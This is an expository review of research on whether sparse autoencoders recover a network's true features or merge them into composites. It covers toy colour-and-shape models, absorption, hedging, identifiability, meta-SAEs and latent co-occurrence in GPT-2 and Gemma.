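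In this dataset, the L1 penalty is lower along the diagonals than along the axes because the true features aren't sparse. The points spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 along each feature's axis. Each diagonal mixes the two features, whose contributions often partly cancel, so the points cluster nearer zero and the penalty is smaller.

Inputs with a single feature favor the axis code. A lone blue of size $a$ has an L1 of $a$ in the axis code but $1.41a$ in the diagonal code, which has to combine "blue square" and "blue circle" so that the shapes cancel. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the same point with a vocabulary that has the word "sidewalktree" but no word for "tree", so an isolated tree becomes a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". If a fraction $q$ of inputs have one feature, the mean L1 is $1 - 0.5q$ for the axis code and $0.943 - 0.236q$ for the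 diagonal code. The axis code therefore has the lower mean L1 once $q$ exceeds about 22%.

| Data | Mean L1, axes | Mean L1, diagonals | Mean L0, axes | Mean L0, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sizes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent sizes | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent sizes, 50% single features | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Independent sizes, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

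Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking in the table if it reduces all activations by the same fraction, because the loss in this experiment measures each error relative to the length of the activation.

At 75%, then, the true features give the SAE a clearly lower loss than the diagonals do. Anders and colleagues list the failures at 75% among the effects of the L1 penalty, but an SAE that still learned the diagonals there had missed a better solution, which points to a problem with optimisation. A theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits this reading. In the limit where nearly every input has a single feature, the true features minimise the SAE's loss, provided that there are enough latents and no two feature directions point partly the same way. The toy model meets both conditions, as its directions are either perpendicular or opposite.

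Till had noticed trouble with optimisation in the matched-size results. The best dictionary for that case has its latents exactly on the diagonals, whatever the L1 weight, but very few of the settings came close to it. Till suspected that the SAEs were getting stuck in local minima because they had so few dimensions, and hence so few parameters. Anders had no explanation either, but reported preliminary signs that larger dictionaries on larger sets of features got stuck less often. The result is more puzzling because the SAEs found the diagonals more cleanly with independent sizes, where the table shows a saving of 6%, than with matched sizes, where the saving is 29%.

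### Could any method have recovered colour and shape?

Another commenter, Shehper, made a broader objection. The SAE receives only points in a plane, and infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes can describe a plane. Shehper argued that the activations therefore contain no information about which axes the experimenters chose, and that no extra term in the loss could recover it. Shehper called the outcome a success because the SAE had found four directions that together describe all the data.

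The reconstruction term is indeed blind to such a choice. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the short proof for a linear autoencoder. If the columns of the decoder $W$ are perpendicular and of length one, and $Q$ is any rotation, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so the rotated decoder gives the same output for every input. Anything that chooses between the two must come from the sparsity penalty or from some other assumption about the features.

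Shehper's claim that the original axes are unrecoverable is right when the sizes are matched but too strong when they are independent. With independent sizes, a scatter plot of the activations is a square with sides parallel to the colour and shape axes, and rotating it would produce a different dataset.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that use this kind of clue. They assume that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources and look for those sources. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) recounts the classical result that the data determine the mixture, up to the order and scale of the sources, if and only if at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Gaussian sources are an exception because a cloud of independent Gaussian values of equal spread is perfectly round. *Foundations of Independent Component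 Analysis* (2026) notes that rotating purely Gaussian sources doesn't change the distribution of the data. If Anders and colleagues had drawn their coordinates from such a distribution, Shehper's objection would have been exactly right.

Blue and red are not independent, since each excludes the other. But the horizontal coordinate, which runs from blue to red, is independent of the vertical one, and both are uniform. ICA could therefore recover the two axes, and with them all four feature directions. The diagonals can also generate the same square, as both Shehper and Anders observed, but only if the values along them depend on each other. For example, a point at the far corner of one diagonal must have a value of zero on the other.

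The data therefore contain the information needed to identify the true features, but the L1 penalty favors the sparsest coordinates, which here differ from the most independent ones. Saito lists the uniform square, a standard example of this difference, as a "(Counter-)Example" in lecture slides on how sparse bases relate to independent ones.

Shehper thought the rotation might do no harm, so long as the SAE finds the right number of directions. In the toy model, one can undo it by adding half of "blue square" to half of "blue circle", which gives back "blue". The rotation doesn't hurt a classifier with access to all the latents, but it does hurt someone who reads latents one at a time, which is how people mostly use SAEs. Anders also doubted that latents would add up so neatly in a language model. He did not see how to recover a latent for the word "the" from three latents for "the" in different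 contexts, if the model has such a feature at all.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

The square is ambiguous partly because a plane has only two dimensions. Peng and colleagues prove that a sparse dictionary is unique under stronger conditions. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $K$ feature directions with positive strengths, and every set of $K$ features occurs together in a rich enough variety of sizes. Suppose also that no weighted combination of up to $2K$ of the directions comes close to cancelling out. Then no other dictionary with the same non-cancelling property, number of latents and limit $K$ can describe all the activations exactly. A dictionary with fewer latents would need at least $2K$ active latents for some inputs.

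The toy model breaks these conditions badly. With $K=2$, they require that no four directions have a weighted sum of zero, but any three directions in a plane already do, and blue and red cancel on their own. Blue and red also never occur together, and with matched sizes the ratio of colour to shape doesn't vary. The ambiguity that Shehper described may therefore be much less serious in a network with thousands of dimensions, but a theorem can't settle whether the features of a real network satisfy the conditions.

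Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study a property that can be checked without knowing the true features. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that this holds when reconstruction is good, the latents involved in any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and the patterns of active latents vary enough that no two latents always fire together.

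They regard agreement between runs as a bare minimum. It can't be more than that, because on the independent-size data nearly all of the SAEs agreed on the diagonals.

Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous, since it may come from the SAE rather than the data. Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, with features that could be positive or negative. When they trained standard TopK SAEs, which allow only positive activations, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. Allowing negative activations raised this to 0.94. A version that also encouraged near-perpendicular latents and had a more powerful encoder reached 0.999, so the data did determine the answer, but the standard SAE was unable to find it.

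### What two colours and two shapes can't test

The experiment shows that an SAE with an L1 penalty can have a lower loss with directions other than the ones that generated its data, and that training can find those directions. The paper's title overstates this result. With matched sizes, the combinations describe the activations at least as well as the parts do. With independent sizes, the SAEs rotated the parts without reducing the number of active latents. The 75% case is the closest to a fair test, and there the loss favours the true features, so the failures are better evidence about training than about sparsity.

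The experiment also did not test Till's main worry, that composites would use up latents and leave rare features with none. All four features were equally common, and the SAE had four latents for them. Anders acknowledged that the features had been rotated, not lost. Till replied that to see any disappear, one would have to vary how often the features occur.

Two groups of two are also a special case because there are as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features and 100 combinations, with each feature occurring in 10% of inputs and each combination in 1%. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the separate features there, except perhaps where one colour nearly always came with one shape. A commenter pointed out that Sharkey and colleagues, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had already recovered the true features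 in a toy model with far more features and dimensions. After a month of further attempts, Anders no longer thought two groups of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

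## When are the separate features recovered?

SAEs recover the true features in some toy models. The clearest case is a control run in Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption. They generated 50-dimensional activations from four perpendicular features that occurred independently, one in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. Each feature had magnitude one whenever it occurred. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty learned one latent per feature, and both its encoder and its decoder matched the true directions.

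Nearly everything about this setup favours separate latents. Each feature has a dimension to itself, the dictionary has no spare latent for a combination, and each rare feature occurs without any of the others in about 68% of its appearances. But in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, four features shared two dimensions, and none appeared alone in the main datasets.

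### Features that rarely appear alone

Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, letting feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, still in 5% of inputs. The SAE merged these two features by absorption, but the latents for the two unrelated features stayed perfect.

In another run, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. This small change weakened the merger considerably. When both features were present, the latent for feature 0 fired at 0.67, which would be 1 with separate latents and 0 with full absorption.

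Their proof for the strict hierarchy extends to this case. As before, $\delta$ is the amount of the general feature that the specific latent's decoder includes. Let $q$ be the fraction of the specific feature's appearances in which the general one is missing. A larger $\delta$ saves $\lambda\delta$ of penalty when the two occur together. But when the specific feature occurs alone, its latent also adds some of a feature that isn't there, which costs an error of $\delta^2$. Ignoring shrinkage, the average change in loss per appearance is

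$$q\,\delta^2 - (1-q)\,\lambda\,\delta$$

which is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda(1-q)}{2q}$$

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With an L1 weight of 0.1, the best $\delta$ is 0.95 for $q=5\%$ but only 0.15 for $q=25\%$. In the control run $q$ was 75%, which gives 0.017 at the same weight. So an L1 penalty favours a trace of merging even between independent features, but the trace is too small to matter. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* likewise reports that absorption under imperfect co-occurrence depends on the strength of the penalty.

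Absorption also requires a latent's encoder and decoder to differ, since the general latent's encoder subtracts the specific feature while its decoder does not. Tying the two, so that each latent uses one direction for both, removed absorption in the same post's toy models. However, chanind and Till found in *Broken Latents* (2024) that tied SAEs still fail in toy settings when they have fewer latents than there are features.

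### Comparing a pair with its members

Bolik and colleagues tested composition more directly, using features that each occurred independently in 20% of inputs with size one. After training ordinary ReLU SAEs, they fed in feature A alone, feature B alone, and then both together. If the SAE represents the features separately, the latents active for the pair should be the union of those active for A and those active for B. Let $U$ be that union and $S$ the set that actually fires for the pair. They used three scores:

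$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S\cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S\cap U|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S\cap U|}{|S\cup U|}$$

Recall is low when the pair doesn't activate latents that its members activate alone, and precision is low when the pair activates latents that neither member activates alone. A dictionary with one latent for A without B, one for B without A and one for the pair would score zero on all three measures. Full absorption would give a recall of one half and a precision of one.

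| Activations | True features | SAE widths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dimensions | 10 to 100 | 8 to 100 | Scores mostly 0.8 to 1.0; recall lower in narrow SAEs |
| 1,000 dimensions | 500 to 5,000 | 20 to 10,000 | Poor when width is far below the number of features, then a sharp rise, generally near equality |
| 640 dimensions, directions from an SAE on the language model Gemma 3 270M | 500 to 2,500 | 20 to 10,000 | Often high at the smallest widths, worst near 200, high again in wide SAEs |

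With enough width, a pair mostly activates the latents of its members, which is evidence against composites replacing the parts. It is weaker evidence that each latent matches one feature, because a single latent that fired for every input would also score 1 on all three measures. Bolik and colleagues give a similar warning about the high scores at the smallest widths, where many inputs may activate the same few coarse latents. With 5,000 features, some SAEs also passed with fewer latents than features, so some of their latents can't have matched only one feature.

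The training data were also less sparse than the test suggests. With 100 features, an average input contains 20 of them, and an input with exactly two should occur about once in the 15 million training activations. With 5,000 features, about 1,000 are active at once, as many as there are dimensions. Bolik and colleagues report qualitatively similar results at higher and lower sparsity, which makes the low sparsity less worrying for the smaller models.

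The interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested harder conditions in 2022. There were twice as many features as dimensions, and the features were randomly correlated, with some much more common than others. L1-trained SAEs still recovered them almost completely, with up to eight times as many latents as features. This worked over an almost tenfold range of L1 weights, though wider dictionaries needed a larger weight.

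But the report's measure of success compares each true feature only with the most similar latent. A dictionary with a latent for each individual feature would get a perfect score even if it also had thousands of composite latents. The result therefore shows that a wide dictionary recovers the separate features, but it doesn't show what the surplus latents encode.

### Too few latents, or too few active at once

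Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that hedging, the merging of correlated features, gets worse as the SAE's dictionary gets smaller. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, so weakening the sparsity penalty would not remove it.

A simple example (not from the paper) shows how this happens. Suppose one latent fires at strength one whenever feature $u$ is present, and feature $v$ has no latent. The SAE can lower its error by using $u$ to predict $v$. If a decoder bias supplies the average amount of $v$ found in inputs without $u$, the best decoder direction for the latent is proportional to

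$$u + \big(P(v \mid u) - P(v \mid \text{not } u)\big)\,v$$

If $v$ occurs in 60% of inputs with $u$ and 30% of those without it, the latent includes 0.3 of $v$. If $v$ instead occurs in 20% of inputs with $u$, the latent includes $-0.1$ of $v$. A feature is absent from another feature's latent only if the two are independent.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that the same thing happens when the SAE has enough latents but isn't allowed to use enough of them at once. The smallest model in the paper had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it an L0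 of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents gained a negative component instead.

Another experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again found every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while with an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. Training goes wrong at the low setting because mixing features reduces the reconstruction error. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary in this case.

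Correlation alone did no harm in these models when the permitted L0 was right. The wrong latents still fire mainly for one feature. A latent that mixes in 0.3 of a correlated feature adds a little of that feature whether or not it is present, so it is not quite a composite in the sense used here. Someone who checks only decoder directions could easily confuse the two.

A low L0 may have affected one of the absorption results. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2, trained on 12 features. The feature frequencies they state give an average of 2.14 active features per input, so the SAE had slightly fewer active latents than there were active features.

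Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. They measure how strongly activations overlap with the decoder directions of latents that should be inactive. In the 50-feature model, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0 of 11. In two small language models, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

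### Combinations missing from the training data

If a dictionary has a latent for each feature, it should handle combinations that were absent from its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests this. In its simplest example, which has three features, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, while the test data pair features 1 and 3. Larger versions have up to 10,000 features, with ten active at a time and more features than dimensions.

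They compared two ways of finding a code. An SAE's encoder computes the whole code in one pass, with weights that training has fitted to the combinations in the training data. The alternative is to keep the decoder $W$ and solve for the code $h$ separately for each activation $x$, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wh \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Their solver, FISTA, starts with every latent at zero. In each round it compares the reconstruction with $x$, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, and shrinks them towards zero. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, less remains for latents with similar directions to explain, so a latent that became active early can return to zero. The result depends only on the activation and the dictionary, so it doesn't matter whether the combination is new.

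FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size when given the true dictionary. Its codes correlated with the true feature strengths at 0.83 or more, even on unseen combinations. The SAEs did much worse, largely because the directions they learned were wrong. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAEs' dictionaries but replaced their one-pass encoders with FISTA, the correlations stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4.

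TopK was an exception with 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes reached a correlation of about 0.87 on unseen combinations. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 features. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary, also did well on small problems but failed on large ones.

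The failures at large sizes are weak evidence about SAEs in practice, because the main experiments used only 5,000 training activations. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appears about five times. The results for 100 features are stronger evidence. Classical dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.98 from 1,000 activations, while in the runs that varied the amount of data, ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000. Still, 100,000 is far fewer than the 15 million that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used.

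A more powerful encoder can also hide the problem. In the three-feature example, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the codes nearly perfect for the combinations in the training data. But the SAE gave every input with the new pair the code for one of the pairs it was trained on. Researchers can't yet run the same test on ordinary text because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

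### Many features in few dimensions

The exact recoveries by Chanin and colleagues and by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso all involved perpendicular features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, and about 20 were active at a time. Each SAE had the correct width and L0, so judging by the earlier experiments, it should have done well.

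When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none of them, though each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and BatchTopK recovered three. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to identify them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

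This is a hard test because the SAEs had only about 100 dimensions for 3,200 features with 20 active. In the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, solving for a code with the true dictionary became reliable once the number of dimensions exceeded about $2k\ln(N/k)$, for $N$ features with $k$ active, which is about 200 here.

Different measures of success can also give conflicting results. A TopK SAE that must activate 20 latents for every input would probably fail Bolik and colleagues' union test, because a pair may activate no more latents than either member does. Yet it was the only one of the four that found the directions.

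When features occurred at more realistic frequencies, from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, TopK recovered 43% of them and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common.

Composites could account for some of these losses. The two most common features would occur together in about 0.4% of inputs. By the earlier estimate for an L1 weight of 0.1, their composite would be worth as much as a latent for a feature that occurs in 0.026% of inputs, and nearly half of the 3,200 features are rarer than that. The SAEs in this study controlled sparsity in other ways, so the figure is only a rough guide. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the latents that match no feature are sums of common ones, which would also come close to testing Till's original worry about rare features.

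### The conditions compared

The last column lists cases that none of these studies settles.

| Condition | Effect on the latents | Study | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Independent features: exact recovery in an easy setup. One feature only ever with another: absorption | Chanin and colleagues | Whether common correlated pairs take latents from rare features |
| Parts appearing alone | Never: directions for combinations. In 5% of the specific feature's appearances: a weaker merger | Anders and colleagues; Chanin and colleagues | Unrelated pairs in many dimensions, with this frequency varied |
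| Size variation | Partial instead of full absorption | Chanin and colleagues | Unrelated pairs in many dimensions |
| Width | Too narrow: correlated features mix. Up to eight times too wide: the parts survive | *Feature Hedging*; *Taking features out of superposition* | What the surplus latents encode |
| Permitted L0 | Too low: every latent mixes. Correct: exact recovery. Too high: some latents mix | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Correlated features in superposition |
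| Encoder type | TopK finds far more directions than three alternatives. Solving input by input does not rescue a bad dictionary | Korznikov and colleagues; Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Whether solving input by input prevents composites of common pairs |

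## Do latents in language models break down into simpler parts?

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, but they can compare latents with one another. Bricken and colleagues found an early sign of composition in a one-layer model. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Other common words, such as "a" and "of", had similar families of latents, as did punctuation marks such as periods.

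### "The" in mathematics

In the smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, a single latent for "the" in mathematics made words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had narrower versions of this latent. The machine learning version promoted "dataset" and "classifier", the abstract algebra version promoted "quotient" and "subgroup", and the gravitation and field theory version promoted "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

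Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and the L1 penalty may push the SAE to merge them. In that case, a better method would find the separate features. Alternatively, the network itself may use a local code, with a feature for each pairing of word and context.

A local code would allow sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, each feature adds directly to the scores of possible next words. If "the" and "physics" were separate features, a physics context would raise the score of "Lagrangian" by the same amount after "the" as after any other word. A single feature for the pair can raise it further in physics text after "the", where a physics noun is likely. Bricken and colleagues thought this explanation was likely to hold to some extent.

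The narrow latents predict different words from each other, but this fits both explanations, because combining "the" with "algebra" would also predict different words from combining "the" with "gravitation". Only a boost to a word's probability larger than the two separate effects added together would favour the local code. The label "word in context" can also be misleading. The latent for "the" in mathematics also fires on "this" and on adjectives like "special", so a better description may be "a mathematical noun phrase comes next", which doesn't divide neatly into a word and a subject.

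### Moving latents between dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues noticed that many of these latents start out in small dictionaries as pure word latents or pure context latents. Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size systematically, using eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They trained all eight on the residual stream at the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

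Leask and colleagues used their stitching method to add the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. The latents needed no conversion because an SAE's output is a sum over its latents. The change in error depended mostly on the cosine similarity between the new latent's decoder direction and the nearest one already in the smaller dictionary.

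If the similarity was below 0.7, adding the latent usually reduced the error. Leask and colleagues call these latents *novel* because they supply information that the small dictionary lacked. One example fires on the phrase "make sure" and has a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary. When this latent fired, the small dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the large dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

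Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the small dictionary, but when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Most of the unmatched latents therefore result from the extra width rather than from chance differences between training runs, so the small dictionary was incomplete.

If the similarity was above 0.7, adding the latent usually made the error worse, because the stitched dictionary then included the same information twice. These *reconstruction* latents have to replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. They turned the 768-latent dictionary into the 12,288-latent one in four stages by alternating additions and swaps.

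The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the wider dictionaries represented much the same information with fewer active latents. Splitting a broad latent into narrower ones that cover the same cases would leave L0 unchanged, so the drop suggests that some latents had merged, through either composition or absorption.

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which is more direct evidence of composition. Leask and colleagues describe these latents as interpolations or compositions. If larger dictionaries only split latents, each resulting latent would have a single parent in the smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had also seen latents both split and merge as dictionary width grew.

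Counting such cases would be a poor way to measure composition, though, because the similarity threshold can miss composites. An equal mix of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it barely passes. A mix in the ratio 1 to 0.5 has similarities of 0.89 and 0.45, so it seems to have only one parent. An equal mix of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel. Such hidden composites can't be typical of the novel latents, because adding them would count the same information twice and raise the error. The threshold can also make a latent look composite when it is close to two others only because all three are similar.

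Stitching also found the two groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, but the best threshold there was 0.4. At that threshold, one direction can match up to six perpendicular parents, so the two models' groups are not directly comparable.

Even the widest GPT-2 dictionary is far from representing each input with a single composite latent. With the sparsity penalty held fixed, L0 (the average number of active latents per input) stayed between 42 and 44 as width grew from 3,072 to 98,304, while the squared error fell from 1.89 to 1.14. The stitching results suggest that L0 barely moved because new latents increase it and merged ones reduce it.

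### An SAE trained on decoder directions

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents of a single dictionary break down into parts. They trained a small SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, to rebuild each of another SAE's decoder directions as a sum of a few *meta-latents*. With nine latents for coloured shapes, for example, a meta-latent for "blue" would help to rebuild "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle".

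Leask and colleagues trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction, so each meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents on average. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | an initial capital E; German; fame; science; outer space; electricity |
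| Rugby | an initial "R"; Ireland; sport; leagues; actions in general |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

Most of the parts make sense, but few people would mention the first letter when defining Einstein or rugby. The activations carry information about spelling as well as meaning, and a decoder direction can include both. Electricity is an odd part for Einstein, who is known for relativity. Californian cities are an even odder part for Android, though many technology companies are based there. These parts seem more like associations in the training text than components of a concept.

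Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions on a larger scale with the language model GPT-4o-mini. The model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it, then a description of each meta-latent from the latents that used it. Given only the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, it then had to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

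This is a fairly easy test. The four wrong answers came from random latents, so a single hint such as "sports" would often be enough to identify rugby. The model had also used the correct latent when writing each meta-latent's description, although one latent in 85 should have little influence. The result shows that the meta-latents carry relevant information, but a decomposition could pass the test while leaving out a great deal.

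The comparison with smaller dictionaries is better evidence. Many meta-latents had close matches in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which was trained on the model's activations rather than on the large dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the most similar directions from ordinary SAEs and retrained its encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Much the same directions therefore help to describe the model's activations as well as to compress the large dictionary.

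Matching the latents of a smaller dictionary doesn't show that meta-latents are the network's basic units. Chanin and colleagues found in toy models that dictionaries that are too narrow mix correlated features, so the smaller dictionary's latents may themselves be mixtures. The result also depends on the meta-SAE's width. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every latent's direction without decomposing any of them.

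### Sums and similarities

The 55% figure is far higher than chance would give, although a meta-SAE might be expected to find some decomposition of any list of directions. In the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 activations, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5% of a random direction's squared length. Training the meta-latents would raise that share, but not nearly to 55%, so the decoder directions must have a good deal in common.

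Latents that share a meta-latent could be similar to one another rather than composed of separate features. Suppose latents come in families, and any two directions in a family have a cosine similarity of 0.55. Each direction is then the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and one meta-latent for the shared part explains 55% of each direction's squared length, even if no latent in the family combines separate features.

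Bricken and colleagues proposed that such families form because features with similar effects on the output need to produce similar activity in the neurons, and so tend to have similar directions. For example, their one-layer model had separate latents for letters and digits in base64, a way of writing data as text. The two predicted largely the same next tokens, so their directions would be close even if neither was built from anything simpler.

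Separate families don't explain the Einstein latent so well, because it shares one direction with scientists and another with German names. Composition predicts this overlap, just as "blue square" belongs with both blue things and squares. But shared effects could also explain it, since a mention of Einstein may make both scientific terms and German names more likely to follow, even if the network represents Einstein as a single feature.

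Even an ideal dictionary, with exactly one latent for each true feature, might decompose into simpler parts. Someone could train a small meta-SAE on it and accept a large error, particularly if rare latents had unusual properties that the meta-SAE could ignore. One reply is that an ideal dictionary's features would be unrelated to one another, so the meta-SAE would find nothing. The 5% estimate supports this reply if the features have unrelated directions. But if the network gives features with similar effects similar directions, an ideal dictionary would decompose too.

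The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. A reconstruction that accounts for 55% of a direction's squared length has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with that direction, only just above the threshold at which Leask and colleagues treated two GPT-2 latents as similar. More meta-latents might explain some of the remainder, but some may be specific to the latent. The six parts of the Einstein latent don't distinguish him very well, since Thomas Edison was also famous, worked with electricity and had a name starting with E.

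Squares can be red and blue things can be circles, but Einstein is always a scientist, famous and German-born. If the network has an Einstein feature that always occurs with these more general features, an SAE can use fewer active latents by adding their directions to Einstein's, which is the geometry of absorption described earlier. On this account, the unexplained part of the direction includes a real feature for Einstein, and the dictionary wrongly adds the general features to it.

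A sum of decoder directions also does not show that the network computes with the parts. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) point out in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that although the decoder adds latents together, later computation can make their effects reinforce or suppress one another. The meta-SAE results are therefore good evidence that many latents are not geometrically atomic, but much weaker evidence about whether they are atomic in the network's computation.

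### Latents that fire together

Decoder directions don't show how often latents are active at the same time. If a dictionary represents a combination with separate latents, those latents should fire together. In a December 2024 study, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that do this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens that activated both by the number that activated at least one. They then removed weak links until the remaining latents formed clusters of at most 200.

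Some latents fired together more often than they would if they were independent, and many fired together less often. As the dictionaries grew wider, co-occurrence became rarer and the clusters shrank. Composition could cause this if a small dictionary has separate latents for "red" and "circle" where a larger one has a single latent for "red circle". Ordinary splitting could also cause it, since separate latents for commas and periods would never fire on the same token.

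One cluster of Gemma latents responded to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent fired in every case, while others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent was stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of", and weaker for "almost all of". The dictionary thus represented intermediate quantities by mixing latents instead of using a separate one for each phrase. In a sparser SAE of the same width, with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, a similar cluster had more distinct categories and less mixing. This would be expected if stronger sparsity pressure favours composites, but it is only one case.

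A cluster in GPT-2 had one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that marked tokens without a leading space. The token "Friday" without a space activated both the Friday latent and the eighth, while "Friday" with a space activated only the Friday latent. Eight latents therefore covered 14 combinations of day and spacing. Viewed alone, the eighth looked like a second latent for Tuesday, so separate latents are not always easier to interpret one at a time.

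Co-occurrence can also come from ambiguity. In GPT-2, different latents responded to "how" in a question ("How did you guys meet?") and "how" as an expression of degree ("how difficult this issue is"). On a phrase such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement, several of them fired at intermediate strengths. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may reflect uncertainty about which reading is correct. If so, the latents stand for alternatives, unlike the parts of a blue square, which are all present at once.

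Even a cluster that looks like a factored code may come from the dictionary rather than the network. Clarke and colleagues found five GPT-2 latents that together encoded a character's position in the part of a web address after the site name, over about ten positions. They note that a wider SAE might have a latent for each position. If so, the combination may not be evidence of how the network represents position. Their examples also came from a search for interpretable clusters, and clusters in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2.

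### Larger models and general concepts

Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on only one GPT-2 dictionary. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the method to Gemma 2 2B and compared ordinary dictionaries with Matryoshka ones, whose first latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest. The meta-SAE results indicated less composition in the Matryoshka dictionaries.

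The follow-up also measured composition more simply, as the average similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. Matryoshka dictionaries scored lower on this measure too. But two directions can be close because their features share a part, as "blue square" and "blue circle" do, or because their features have similar effects, and the measure can't distinguish these cases. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which penalised decomposability during training and tested this on GPT-2 Large, has the same ambiguity, although it also used measures that don't depend on decoder directions.

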